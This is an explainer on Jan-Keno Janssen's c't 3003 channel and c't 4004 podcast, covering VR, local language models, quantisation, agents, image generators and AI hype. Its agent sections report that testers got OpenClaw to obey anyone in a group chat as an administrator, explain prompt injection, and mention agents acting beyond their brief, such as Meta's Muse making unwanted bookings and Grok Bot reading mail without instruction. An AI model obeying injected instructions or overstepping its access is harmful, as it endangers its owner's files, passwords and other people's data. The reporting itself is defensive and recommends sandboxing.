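# Jan-Keno Janssen's German video explainers on language models and AI hype

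## Who is Jan-Keno Janssen, and what is c't 3003?

Jan-Keno Janssen is a German technology journalist and an editor at c't, a computer magazine known for its own product tests and published by Heinz Heise in Hanover since 1983. He hosts the magazine's YouTube channel, c't 3003, and since late 2025 he has also discussed technology with Christian Lutz-Weicken on a podcast, c't 4004. Both cover new consumer technology, from smartphones to electric scooters. A good part of the coverage is now about artificial intelligence, including chatbots, AI programs that run on a home computer, and image and video generators. Janssen approaches AI as someone who tests products for potential users.

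### Virtual reality before AI

Janssen earlier covered virtual reality. He signed the editorial and wrote the lead article for *Virtual Reality* (2016), a c't wissen special issue. It came out when expectations for the technology were at their height. Oculus had shipped tens of thousands of its Rift headsets, the Vive from HTC and Valve was on sale, and Sony's PlayStation VR was due that October.

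In the editorial, Janssen complained that virtual reality fans have a hard time because enthusiasm doesn't convince people who haven't tried the technology. Sceptics tell them it is just a Nintendo Wii with a screen in front of the head. He offered readers a cardboard headset, which came with the magazine and needed only a smartphone. He conceded that its picture could not match that of the real headsets, but said it would give readers a feeling for the technology's "revolutionary potential" so they could judge for themselves. The editorial, published five years before Facebook renamed itself Meta, ends with Janssen saying that he might see readers in the metaverse.

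The lead article, *Die virtuelle Revolution* ("The virtual revolution"), mostly explains how the illusion arises. Parts of the wearer's mind take the artificial world for real, and fear shows this best. In one of Valve's demos, the floor opens onto a chasm, and people in the headset stop abruptly at the edge although they know they are looking at a display. Janssen traced the illusion to a wide field of view and to tracking. Magnifying lenses in front of the displays provide the wide view, which has a black rim like that of diving goggles. Tracking transfers the wearer's movements to the virtual world, and the devices differed in what they tracked. A phone in a cardboard holder senses only how the head tilts and turns. The Rift, the PlayStation headset and the Vive also track the head's position in the room, the first two with cameras and the Vive with lasers.

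He also described what did not work yet. Only the Vive had hand controllers, and without hands, he wrote, a person in virtual reality often feels like a patient with locked-in syndrome. He described 360-degree films as ordinary videos pasted onto the inside of a sphere, mostly without depth and visibly pixelated even when the source was 4K. He expected readers to need patience before the first demos grew into games that could hold their interest beyond the initial "wow". The same issue has an article on simulation sickness, and its game reviews include a nausea scale.

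The introduction above the article has both attitudes in it: companies like Oculus had stoked the hype for three years, and virtual reality was well on its way to setting off a technological revolution. Ten years later, that revolution has not arrived, and headsets are still a niche product compared with phones and games consoles. Janssen was openly a fan of the 2016 devices but still listed their defects, and his account of what they could and could not do has held up much better than the forecast. That difference is worth remembering when the subject is AI.

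### The channel

Janssen later moved from print to video, and c't 3003 was running by December 2023. Heise's *c't 3003* (2025), a fact sheet for advertisers from February of that year, still lists two presenters, Janssen and Johannes Börnsen. By April 2026 the team had grown to four and no longer included Börnsen. Heise's *YouTube*, a sales page, lists Janssen, Lukas Rumpler, Sahin Erengil and Pascal Schewe. Heise adds that more than 60 c't editors support the channel with their expertise. That is advertising copy, but there is some evidence of this cooperation. Heise online's *Wir haben ein 3003-Video mit ArtCraft geschnitten!*, a video about cutting an episode with an alternative to Adobe's software, has a link below it to a colleague's written test of such programs on heise.de.

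The number of subscribers to c't 3003 grew by more than half in under two years. In *c't 3003* (2024), heise reported 149,000 subscribers as of July 2024 and promised advertisers at least 50,000 views per video in the first four weeks, with well over 200,000 possible for some topics. Heise's *c't 3003 Sponsoring* (2025) lists 191,000 subscribers for June 2025, and the count reached 234,000 by April 2026. The promised views rose less, to at least 70,000 in February 2025, and were still about 70,000 in 2026. These numbers all come from a sales department, but YouTube shows subscriber and view counts publicly, which limits how much anyone could exaggerate them. c't 3003 is the largest of the YouTube channels that heise offers to advertisers. The general channel of heise and c't has 166,000 subscribers, and the publisher's weekly talk show has 164,000 but only about 5,000 views per video.

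The viewers' demographics are less certain. Heise gives advertisers a target group that is 93 percent male, with 63 percent aged 16 to 44. These figures come from AWA 2024, a German survey of media use, and seem to describe c't readers who watch online video, who are not quite the same group as c't 3003's viewers.

A new video appears every Friday and usually runs for 10 to 20 minutes. YouTube is the main outlet, and Heise also uses TikTok and Instagram. The publisher also hosts the videos on its own server using PeerTube, free software for running a video site independently of the large platforms. Articles on heise.de accompany some of the videos, and the channel has a newsletter called the "3003-Hype-Newsletter".

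The newsletter's name gives a fair idea of the humour. *c't 3003 wird 40* ("c't 3003 turns 40"), a spoof interview that c't published in December 2023, makes fun of the presenter and the publisher as much as the technology. It is set in 2062 in Janssen's "digital loft" in orbit around the Earth, over a frozen supermarket cake. Janssen wonders whether the team might try publishing something on paper again, even though there are hardly any trees left. The interviewer runs out of battery before the end. Asked for a closing rap, Janssen declines, asks whether anybody has a little AI on them, and then shouts a few lines of nonsense about hydropower.

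### How an AI video works

The AI videos use few technical terms. A language model, the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned to predict text. It calculates the most probable next word from the conversation so far, adds that word and repeats. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) notes in a podcast that many specialists did not expect such a simple procedure to produce so much apparent intelligence.

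The network stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are a very large set of numbers. In *Lokale KI ist nicht neutral*, the consultant Januschewsky (2026) defines an open-weight model as a language model that anyone can run on their own hardware because they can freely download its weights. When people run such a model on their own computer, it is a local model. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or the files on a computer, so it can carry out a task in several steps, using the result of one step to choose the next. Developers call the software that supplies the tools and instructions the harness.

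heise online's *Was ich über lokale KI gelernt habe* ("What I have learned about local AI"), from August 2026, is a good example of how the channel presents such things. The title is in the first person, and so is the description, which starts with the admission that the speaker has no idea where to begin. A concrete recommendation follows immediately. Viewers with 16 gigabytes of fast memory, the kind found on a graphics card, should use "Qwen-3.6-35b-A3B (Q4_K_M)", for example with OpenCode, and there is separate advice for those who have 24.

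The German around that recommendation is what one friend would write to another, with the informal plural "nutzt" ("use"). The name in the middle is pure jargon, and it does break down into parts:

- Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.
- "35b" stands for 35 billion parameters, and "A3B" means that only about three billion of them are at work on any one word.
- "Q4_K_M" denotes a compressed version that stores most parameters with roughly four bits each. The technical term for this compression is quantisation.

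OpenCode is a harness for programming tasks. A viewer who understands none of this can still find the right file by pasting the name into a search field, which may be the best reason to put the name in the description without explaining it.

The description is unsigned, and its "I" is not necessarily Janssen. The blogger Spaan (2026), in *s3ntube · Was ich über lokale KI gelernt habe*, lists the video under c't 3003, where Janssen is one of four presenters. The same caution applies to much of the channel's output. A recommendation in a video description is primarily the channel's, and can be attributed to Janssen only where he signs it or is recognisably the speaker.

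A follow-up from November 2026, heise online's *Lokale KI*, shows more clearly how the channel tests. According to its full title, the video is about what runs on the viewer's own machine. Spaan (2026), in *s3ntube · Lokale KI*, reproduces the chapter list, which begins with the current state of things and a "giraffe test". Memory and quantisation come next, followed by more than seven minutes on the test devices and the measurements, and only then installation, agents and the differences between Linux, Windows and macOS. The description links to the recommended model and to the software for running another one, so anybody with suitable hardware can download the same files and check the results on their own computer. Janssen had put a cardboard headset in the magazine in 2016 for much the same reason.

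### c't 4004

The podcast is looser. Janssen and Lutz-Weicken discuss the week's technology news and what happens behind the scenes of tech journalism. The show's description calls Lutz-Weicken Janssen's friend and says the result is at worst a weekly review and at best magic. The second episode's tagline was that the show is only genuine with anglicisms, and the channel uses them too.

A regular segment is the "Take der Woche" ("take of the week"), a deliberately pointed opinion. Early show notes on the *c't 4004* page of Rephonic, a podcast database, include the claims that film trailers are diabolical, that podcasts are the last medium not driven by a mania for clicks, and that the classifieds site Kleinanzeigen is dead for anything that has to be shipped. In another take, a host endorsed the dead internet theory, which claims that bots and machine-made content now account for much of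 what is online. The format encourages exaggeration, so a one-line take in the show notes is evidence that one of the two hosts argued something that day, but weaker evidence that he would defend it at length. It is also weaker evidence of which host argued it.

Heise tells advertisers on its page *The Best Buddies podcast* that a new episode comes out every Thursday, runs 40 to 70 minutes, and also appears as a video on the c't 3003 channel. The weekly schedule is roughly right, as the hosts had reached episode 22 by early May 2026, close to one a week since the start. Rephonic lists the show as twice monthly, but based on only five episodes. The stated length is less reliable, since episode 22, on Meta and keyloggers, ran for an hour and 56 minutes.

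c't 4004 ranked third on Apple Podcasts' *Technologie* page for Germany on 8 May 2026, behind *Apfelfunk*, a podcast about Apple, and *Tech, KI & Schmetterlinge* by the writer Sascha Lobo. Heise's *heiseshow* came fourth. An undated listing on Rephonic ranks c't 4004 fifth in Germany, 15th in Switzerland and 18th in Austria. These charts don't include listener numbers, but the ranks are high for a show that was about half a year old.

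### Who pays for it

Heise funds the channel at least partly through sponsorship. It offers each episode of c't 3003 to a single sponsor, at a price that depends on how long and how visibly the product appears. On its 2026 sales page, up to 30 seconds at the beginning of the video costs €6,200, and about 60 seconds with the product in view costs €8,200. Heise recommends the first option for software and the second for hardware. Selling all 52 Fridays of a year at list price would bring in roughly €320,000 to €430,000 before tax. This is an upper limit, because some episodes may have no sponsor and Heise may give discounts.

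The 2024 price list also had a third package, product placement for €13,500, which heise described as the "targeted and exclusive integration" of a sponsor's product for at least four weeks. The 2026 page no longer includes it. Heise also sells advertising around c't 4004, but lists no prices for it and asks interested companies to get in touch.

Sponsors of the video channel send in a briefing ten working days before the broadcast and can approve their segment in advance. According to Heise, this right covers only the advertisement, not the rest of the video. The tension is still obvious, because the companies most likely to buy a spot make the kind of hardware and software that the channel reviews. The team is open about the arrangement. For instance, a link under heise online's *Open-Source Smartwatch (für Nerds)* leads to a separate video on how the channel finances itself. In the AI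 coverage, the risk also varies with the product. Sellers of graphics cards and paid chatbot subscriptions have advertising budgets and a direct interest in good reviews, whereas the maker of a free, downloadable model gains no sale when a viewer follows the recommendation.

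## What do his tests of chatbots, agents and local models show?

Most people know language models as chatbots hosted on the servers of companies such as OpenAI and Google. In a c't 4004 episode from late 2025, Janssen reacted to a psychological analysis that one of them, Google's Gemini 3, had produced from an audio file. The show notes describe him as both impressed and frightened. Gemini accepts sound directly, so its analysis can draw on how somebody talks as well as on the words. Earlier chatbots usually had to convert speech into text first, which lost tone, pace and hesitation.

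Nobody can judge how good the analysis was without an independent assessment of the same speaker, and people readily accept vague descriptions of their personality as accurate, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. But being frightened makes sense even if the analysis was mediocre, because anyone with a recording of another person can now get such a profile within minutes, and an employer or an ex-partner may believe it.

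When c't 3003 tests local models, the team chooses the model file, the computer and the settings, so it can measure how each affects speed as well as judge the answers.

### How 21 gigabytes fit into 16

In August, the channel recommended the Q4_K_M version of Qwen-3.6-35b-A3B for 16 GB of fast memory, even though the file is bigger than 16 GB.

Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per parameter, so 35 billion parameters take up 70 GB. Quantisation shrinks them by rounding. The software splits the parameters into small blocks, records the lowest value and a step size for each block, and stores each parameter as the number of steps above that lowest value. Four bits allow 16 numbers, from 0 to 15. If the values in a block run from −0.30 to 0.45, the step size is 0.05. A parameter of 0.12 is then stored as 8, which the software later converts back to 0.10. One such error hardly matters,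 but there are billions of them, and with fewer than about four bits the answers usually start to get noticeably worse.

The step sizes need some space too, and Q4_K_M keeps some of the more sensitive parameters at about six bits. The average is roughly 4.8 bits per parameter:

35 billion × 4.8 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 21 GB

*Using Local Coding Agents*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka, gives the download size as about 22 GB, which would be 5.0 bits per parameter. The estimate is about 5 percent too low, but close enough for deciding whether a model will run on a given computer.

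The recommendation works because Qwen-3.6-35b-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. dzx.fr's *Local AI coding with llama.cpp and OpenCode* explains that such a model divides its parameters among many "experts", and a router activates only some of them for each token (a word or part of a word). A dense model uses all its parameters every time. With 3 billion active parameters, the computer reads about 1.8 GB per token instead of 21 GB.

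The router picks different experts from one token to the next, so the other 32 billion parameters have to stay available. They can be stored in the computer's main memory, which is slower than a graphics card's memory but much cheaper.

The cost in speed is easy to estimate, since the speed of a language model with a single user depends mainly on how fast the computer can read the parameters. Take a graphics card that reads 450 GB per second and main memory that reads 90, both ordinary values for a home computer. About 13 GB of the model go on the card, because the conversation and the display need room as well, and the remaining 8 GB go into main memory. If the active experts are spread evenly over both, each token takes about 2.5 milliseconds of reading on the card and 7.6 in main memory. That allows about 100 tokens per second. The same calculation for Qwen 3.8-27b, a dense model that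 the channel recommended in November, gives a very different result:

| | Qwen-3.6-35b-A3B | Qwen 3.8-27b |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in total | 35 billion | 27 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 3 billion | 27 billion |
| Size at 4.8 bits per parameter | 21 GB | 16.2 GB |
| Data to read per token | 1.8 GB | 16.2 GB |
| Upper limit with 13 GB on the card | about 100 tokens per second | about 15 tokens per second |

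Real computers don't reach these limits, but the model with the larger file is still several times faster, because most of the file is unused at any one moment.

The short recommendation leaves out that a computer with 16 GB of fast memory also needs plenty of slow memory. HKI's *Local AI model + OpenCode*, a guide from a research institute in Jena, lists more than 12 GB of graphics memory and about 25 GB of main memory as requirements for the same model. Raschka's figure of 30 to 40 GB is about the same in total. A gaming PC with a 16 GB graphics card and 32 GB of main memory is therefore enough, but a Mac with 16 GB isn't. Apple's current computers use a single pool of memory for everything, and the model file alone would be too big for it.

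Other users came to similar conclusions about the model. Sagrista Selles, in *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, had tried several families of local models but got little productive work out of the versions that ran on consumer hardware. The Qwen 3.6 models changed that, and they ran easily on common set-ups such as a 16 GB graphics card. The investor Tunguz, in *local coding models*, went through more than 500 comments in a Hacker News discussion among programmers about replacing ChatGPT or Claude with a local model. Qwen-3.6-35b-A3B accounted for 33 percent of the model mentions and the dense 27b version for 20 percent. People who had given up on local models were probably less likely to comment, so these figures are better evidence that the channel chose a popular local model than of how well that model replaced a hosted one.

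### What changed by November

The August advice changed after about ten weeks. In the description of the November video, heise online links to Qwen 3.8 Flash Next and "also recommends" Qwen 3.8-27b. Neither this description nor the August one names a presenter, so the advice is best credited to c't 3003 as a whole.

Following the newer advice takes more work. In August, viewers needed only one file and a general-purpose program. Flash Next comes with a link to Strata, a specialised runtime (a runtime is the program that loads a model and does the calculations). According to the chapter list that Spaan reproduces, the video first explains how to install an ordinary runtime, then spends another minute and a half on specialised ones.

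The "giraffe test" takes up only two minutes of the video, far less than the measurements, so viewers probably learn more about how fast the models run than about how good their answers are. That emphasis makes sense for somebody about to buy a graphics card, but it is less helpful for choosing between two models that both run well.

Speeds depend heavily on the runtime. AkitaOnRails' blog series *local models* reports tests of Flash Next on an RTX 5090, a very expensive consumer card with 32 GB of memory. The model produced about 159 tokens per second with the Strata runtime. In another comparison on the same card, a version compressed to about two bits reached 259 tokens per second with Strata and 400 with a rival runtime called Basalt, so changing the runtime alone made it about 54 percent faster. A speed measured in a video can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if nobody releases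 a new model.

The two-bit version also scored 100 in all six of the blog's hard runs, which is surprising for such strong compression. Testers often measure the damage from quantisation with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a test text. But CorrelAid's *Wir haben AGI zuhause* ("We have AGI at home") points out that a good perplexity score doesn't automatically mean human-like output. It therefore makes sense to test the compressed file on real tasks too, though six runs are only a start.

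Qwen 3.8-27b has a different problem, which is that it reasons for too long by default. Reasoning here means the text a model writes for itself before it answers. When the developer Simon Willison asked for a drawing, the model spent several minutes on colours and style, then produced a beautiful animated circle he had not asked for. Willison calls it a great model with a terrible default setting and recommends starting with little or no reasoning. According to Tunguz in *birds dont fly like planes neither does ai*, small models need so much reasoning because they have memorised less than large ones and must work more out from first principles. At 15 tokens per second on the home computer in the table, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take five and a half minutes, so a viewer with a 16 GB card may still be better off with the August recommendation.

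### Agents

OpenCode, the harness the channel suggested in August, is a common choice. HKI's guide also pairs it with Qwen, and in the Hacker News discussion it had 45 percent of mentions, second to another harness, Pi, with 49 percent.

The harness affects the results as well as the convenience. Raschka cites a May 2026 Nvidia benchmark in which a small Qwen model programmed best in Qwen-Code, the harness from the model's own developer, and assumes that this is even more true of the newer Qwen 3.6 models. If so, someone disappointed by one of them in OpenCode may be blaming the model for a problem with the harness. The November video's chapter on harnesses and agents lasts only about two minutes.

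c't 3003 had already tried out a much more ambitious agent in early 2026. OpenClaw, by the developer Peter Steinberger, can surf the internet, install software and change its own code, and its users can give it full access to their computer. They send it instructions in a terminal, a web chat or a messenger such as Telegram. heise online's *OpenClaw* summarises the channel's test. The article carries the initials "bsc" and mentions no presenter, so its judgements are not Janssen's.

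On a powerful Linux computer, OpenClaw installed a local image generator and, by itself, a speech generator so that it could answer aloud. Nobody had to write out the steps, and Janssen found the result quite impressive.

The experiments also cost more than $100 in fees for Anthropic's hosted models in just over a day and a half. At that rate, a month of continuous use would cost about $2,000. An agent needs many more tokens than a chat because it repeatedly sends the model its instructions, the files it has read and the results of earlier steps.

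The testers also got OpenClaw to treat everyone in a group chat as an administrator whom it had to obey. This is closely related to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an e-mail that the agent reads. A language model receives its owner's orders and everybody else's text in the same stream, and cannot reliably tell them apart. With a chatbot, the result is usually a silly answer, but OpenClaw can delete files, and Steinberger has provided an add-on that gives it access to the passwords in 1Password. heise online recommends running such programs in a sandbox, preferably two, and warns against ever using OpenClaw with real data on a Mac.

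Running a local model instead would eliminate the fees, and OpenClaw supports this on sufficiently powerful computers, but the security problem would remain. The danger comes from what the agent can access, and a local model can be just as easy to manipulate as one in a data centre.

The channel returned to the subject on 13 November 2026 with "Home Assistant with AI: creepy and good", a video about letting a model control lights and other devices at home. s3nnet's *s3ntube · Home Assistant mit KI* credits the concept and editorial work to Lukas Rumpler, another member of the team. The video covers local and hosted models and spends three and a half minutes on security.

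### How close are local models to hosted ones?

Cost and privacy are both reasons to run a model locally. Privacy matters for a voice assistant, for example, because it puts a microphone in the living room. A Heise video from October 2026 on building one opens with the question of why anybody would want a local assistant, and later compares it with Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant. Spaan (2026), in *s3ntube · Mein EIGENER Sprachassistent*, also lists chapters on security and the limits of the local version.

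Open-weight models have come close to good hosted models in quality but haven't caught up with the best. AkitaOnRails did almost 70 benchmark runs for a comparison in October 2026 and found the best open models close to Sonnet 5, which belongs to Anthropic's middle tier, below Opus. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis, who runs a small software business and wants local models to succeed, rejects the popular claim that Qwen's 27b and 35b models are nearly as good as Opus. Ellis does report, with caveats, that local models have been valuable to the business.

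Running a model on ordinary hardware reduces quality surprisingly little. Flash Next scored 91 on AkitaOnRails' benchmark on the RTX 5090, only 1.5 points less than on the B300, a data-centre chip. Speed is the bigger problem. At 159 tokens per second, an agent needs about two minutes to write 20,000 tokens, which the blogger found too slow for daily work, even though that rate is far faster than anyone can read. The faster options cost as much as a server. Most viewers with a 16 GB card will have to wait even longer or choose a smaller model.

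## What does he say about generated media, AI hype and AI risk?

In the last c't 4004 episode of 2025, Janssen and Lutz-Weicken discussed "image generators that are creepy". It is unclear from the show notes on Rephonic which generators they meant or which host found them creepy. They may have been discussing Google's Nano Banana Pro, Flux.2 from the German company Black Forest Labs or Z-Image from Alibaba, which had all come out within about a week in November.

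### What makes an image generator creepy

According to heise online's *FLUX.2*, the new model accepts up to ten reference images, while its predecessor took only one. Black Forest Labs wanted characters, products and styles to stay the same across images. An advertiser can use this to show the same shoe in twenty scenes, but someone could just as easily use ten photos of a colleague to fake pictures of them. The developers also promised legible text in memes, infographics and user interface mock-ups, which would make the model useful for faking screenshots of chats too.

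Flux.2 is a flow model. In training, the developers mix each picture with random noise, and the network learns to predict the difference between the two. For a single value in the picture, the mixture is:

mixture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

Here t runs from 0 (only the picture) to 1 (only noise). With a picture value of 0.8, a noise value of 0.2 and t at 0.5, the mixture is 0.5. The correct prediction for picture minus noise is 0.6, and adding half of that to the mixture gives back 0.8. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network can only make a rough guess at that point, so the program moves a small part of the way towards the predicted picture, runs the network again and repeats this, often a few dozen times. The prompt and the reference images are inputs at every step, so they influence the result.

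The open version of Flux.2 has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 GB at 16 bits each, too much for any consumer graphics card. Z-Image has 6 billion and needs only 12 GB. Black Forest Labs then released Flux 2 "klein" ("small") in January 2026, in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, these take up 8 and 18 GB, plus memory for the part that reads the prompt. The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing* names the RTX 3090, a 2020 card with 24 GB, as an example of the hardware klein runs on. Klein can also edit existing photos, and Black Forest Labs offers base versions for fine-tuning, or further training, on the user's own pictures.

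A company that hosts an image generator can refuse a request or close a user's account, but nobody can do that once the model is on the user's own computer. This is a drawback of local AI, which c't 3003 otherwise has good reasons to recommend.

"Creepy" was, if anything, too mild a word. Photoshop has made fakes possible for decades, but a good one used to take skill and hours of work, and most people who might have wanted one never bothered. Events soon showed how much that effort had mattered. From the end of December 2025, users of X had its chatbot Grok undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Grok runs on its developer's servers, so the company could have blocked these requests from the start.

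### Is the internet dead?

The take of the week in the second episode of c't 4004 was that the dead internet theory is "unfortunately really true". The take may be Lutz-Weicken's rather than Janssen's, because the notes don't name Janssen in this item, though they do in the next one, on Gemini 3.

The theory became popular through an anonymous forum post in 2021. Its author believed that companies and governments had filled the internet with bots to manipulate the remaining people. Most people who cite the theory today leave out the conspiracy and keep only the claim about how much content is machine-made. Several organisations had measured this by the time of the episode.

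The best-known figure is the least helpful because it counts bots that request pages but rarely write any. The security company Imperva classified 51 percent of web traffic in 2024 as automated, including search engine crawlers, price-comparison programs and attempts to guess passwords.

Graphite, a search marketing firm, looked at the writing itself. It ran an AI detector over 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025, and found that machines had written about half of the new ones since November 2024. Detectors make mistakes, so Graphite checked this one too. It wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6 percent of the articles that Graphite had generated for the test. Correcting for both errors hardly changes the result:

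(0.50 − 0.042) ÷ (0.994 − 0.042) = 0.48

A bigger problem is text that a person and a language model wrote together, which doesn't fit into either category.

These articles have far fewer readers relative to their number. Graphite found that only 14 percent of the articles in Google's search results were machine-written. The gap is even larger in music. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that 34 percent of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated. Such tracks accounted for only about 0.5 percent of streams that year, and Deezer considered up to 70 percent of those streams fraudulent. So in late 2025 the take was roughly right about what was being uploaded but wrong about what people read and listened to.

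The gap exists because production costs almost nothing. In September 2025, the company Inception Point AI was publishing about 3,000 AI-generated podcast episodes a week for around a dollar each, and said that an episode made a profit with 20 listeners. Content that hardly anybody wants can therefore still be profitable. This also counts against another c't 4004 claim, that podcasts are the last medium not driven by a mania for clicks.

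The best argument that the theory is not alarming enough is that a few bots in a forum full of people can do more harm than a million unread articles, and counts of articles and songs miss bots in discussions. In an experiment that became public in April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models post more than a thousand comments in a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The bots invented life stories, including that of a rape victim. Users credited them more than a hundred times with changing somebody's view, apparently without noticing that they were bots.

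### Hype

In October 2026, c't 3003 tested ArtCraft, a set of programs that imitates Photoshop, PowerPoint and other well-known software, by editing one of the team's own videos with it. ArtCraft was made by vibe coding, in which people describe what they want and a language model writes the program. If this works well, it is a problem for companies that sell expensive software. heise online introduces the result by asking whether Adobe might not like it.

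This is a harder test than a demonstration by the developer, because an episode needs cutting, sound, titles and a file that YouTube accepts, and a serious fault in any of them would stop the work. However, one finished video doesn't show how often the program crashed or how much longer the job took, and professional editors can work around faults that would stop a beginner.

André Kramer, a c't editor, tried the imitations of Photoshop and Lightroom and wrote the verdict. s3nnet's *s3ntube · Adobe-Konkurrenz* describes a podcast episode in which he called ArtCraft "insanely interesting" as a concept study but said that it had to be judged a little differently as a tool for productive work. His article's headline refers to "supposed" Adobe alternatives. Kramer assessed the photo programs, so his judgement doesn't automatically apply to video editing, and it isn't Janssen's. But Janssen's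 reaction to the agent OpenClaw also began with how well it worked.

Developers' own benchmark figures are a more common form of AI marketing, and they can look more precise than they are. Flux 3, the successor to Flux.2, also makes video and sound. *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, a community post on Hugging Face, reports what Black Forest Labs itself called early evaluations, in which people compared ten-second clips from two models. They preferred Flux 3 to Luma Ray 3.2 in 93 percent of cases, to Runway Gen-4.5 in 77 percent and to Seedance 2.0 in 52 percent. The first two are clear wins, but the third could easily be chance, because a two-point lead over an even split needs about 2,400 comparisons to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

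Independent tests are therefore useful. Spaan (2026), in *s3ntube · Video-KI-Modelle im Mega-Test!*, lists a comparison of seven video models, including Flux 3, Seedance 2.5 and Google's Veo 3.1, as a c't 3003 video. That label is probably a mistake, so the video's ratings shouldn't be credited to Janssen. The video lasts more than an hour and three quarters, whereas the channel's episodes usually run for 10 to 20 minutes. It also contains a three-minute advertisement for Higgsfield, a company that sells access to video generators, and returns to the sponsor at the end, but the longest spot on Heise's 2026 price list is about 60 seconds.

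c't 3003 itself needs the attention that hype brings. It sells sponsors a minimum number of views, and the title of the ArtCraft video ends with an astonished emoji. The hosts are aware of this. The last podcast episode of 2025, the one with the take on podcasts and click mania, opens its notes with an assurance that the title is NOT clickbait.

### Surveillance, social media and AGI

The third c't 4004 episode has the tagline "Tolkien didn't deserve this", which probably refers to Palantir, a US company named after the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. Its software lets police forces and armies search many databases at once. The notes include the question "Everything OK, Alex Karp from Palantir?", with a link to a moment half an hour into a video. The question makes fun of Karp, the company's chief executive, but doesn't state a position on surveillance.

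That position matters in Germany, where police in several states use Palantir's software. Supporters of the software argue that it only connects data the police already have. Opponents reply that combining the data reveals new things about witnesses, victims and others who aren't suspects. The Federal Constitutional Court took this concern seriously. In February 2023 it declared the rules for such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional, but it allowed the method itself under stricter conditions.

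Critics also object to the police depending on a US supplier. The channel's advice on local models can reduce this dependence for private users, since a downloaded model keeps working even if a US company changes its prices or terms. However, the language models that c't 3003 recommended in August and November are Chinese, so users still depend on a foreign developer for the next version. Black Forest Labs is a German alternative for image generation.

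The same episode covered "social media from 16", the minimum age that Australia introduced in December 2025 and that the European Parliament had called for in November. The note lists the topic without giving an opinion. These notes don't list human extinction or AGI (artificial general intelligence, which would match people at nearly all intellectual work) as topics, but that doesn't show what Janssen thinks of either.

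heise online's October 2026 conversation *Messer, Gabel, Schere, KI (mit Stefan Schulz)* is easy to mistake for one of his. Its title comes from a German rhyme used to warn small children off knives, forks, scissors and flames. The question in its description is whether technology is just a clever knife or rather a gauge of what is happening in society anyway, a pun on *Gradmesser* ("gauge"), which contains the German word for knife.

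The talk is most likely an episode of c't's *Haken dran*, a social media podcast hosted by Gavin Karlmeier. Its episodes are on the same Heise server and have the guest's name in brackets in the title, as in heise online's *Es ist nicht alles Gold, was hakt (mit Dominik Hammes)*. Whatever Schulz and the host concluded about the knife isn't evidence of Janssen's view.

### Agents with too much access

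The danger c't 3003 demonstrated most concretely was OpenClaw obeying strangers in a group chat. Heise online advises using a sandbox and no real data. An enthusiast could fairly call that too cautious, because a personal assistant is of little use if it can't see its owner's e-mails or calendar.

Later incidents support the warning. The chapter list of *Der Agent hat meine Hausaufgaben gefressen! (mit Nora Hespers)* (Karlmeier, 2026) includes an item on Meta's agent Muse, involving other people's bank balances and chats and an unwanted Airbnb booking, and another on Grok Bot going through e-mails, calendars and notes without being told to. Both products come from large companies and have far more users than an experimental program that people had to install themselves.

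Karlmeier also covers the messenger Signal blocking screenshots because of AI agents. This points to a gap in the sandbox advice, which only protects people who follow it. An agent can still read the messages of someone who has never installed one, if the person they are chatting with has given it access to the screen.
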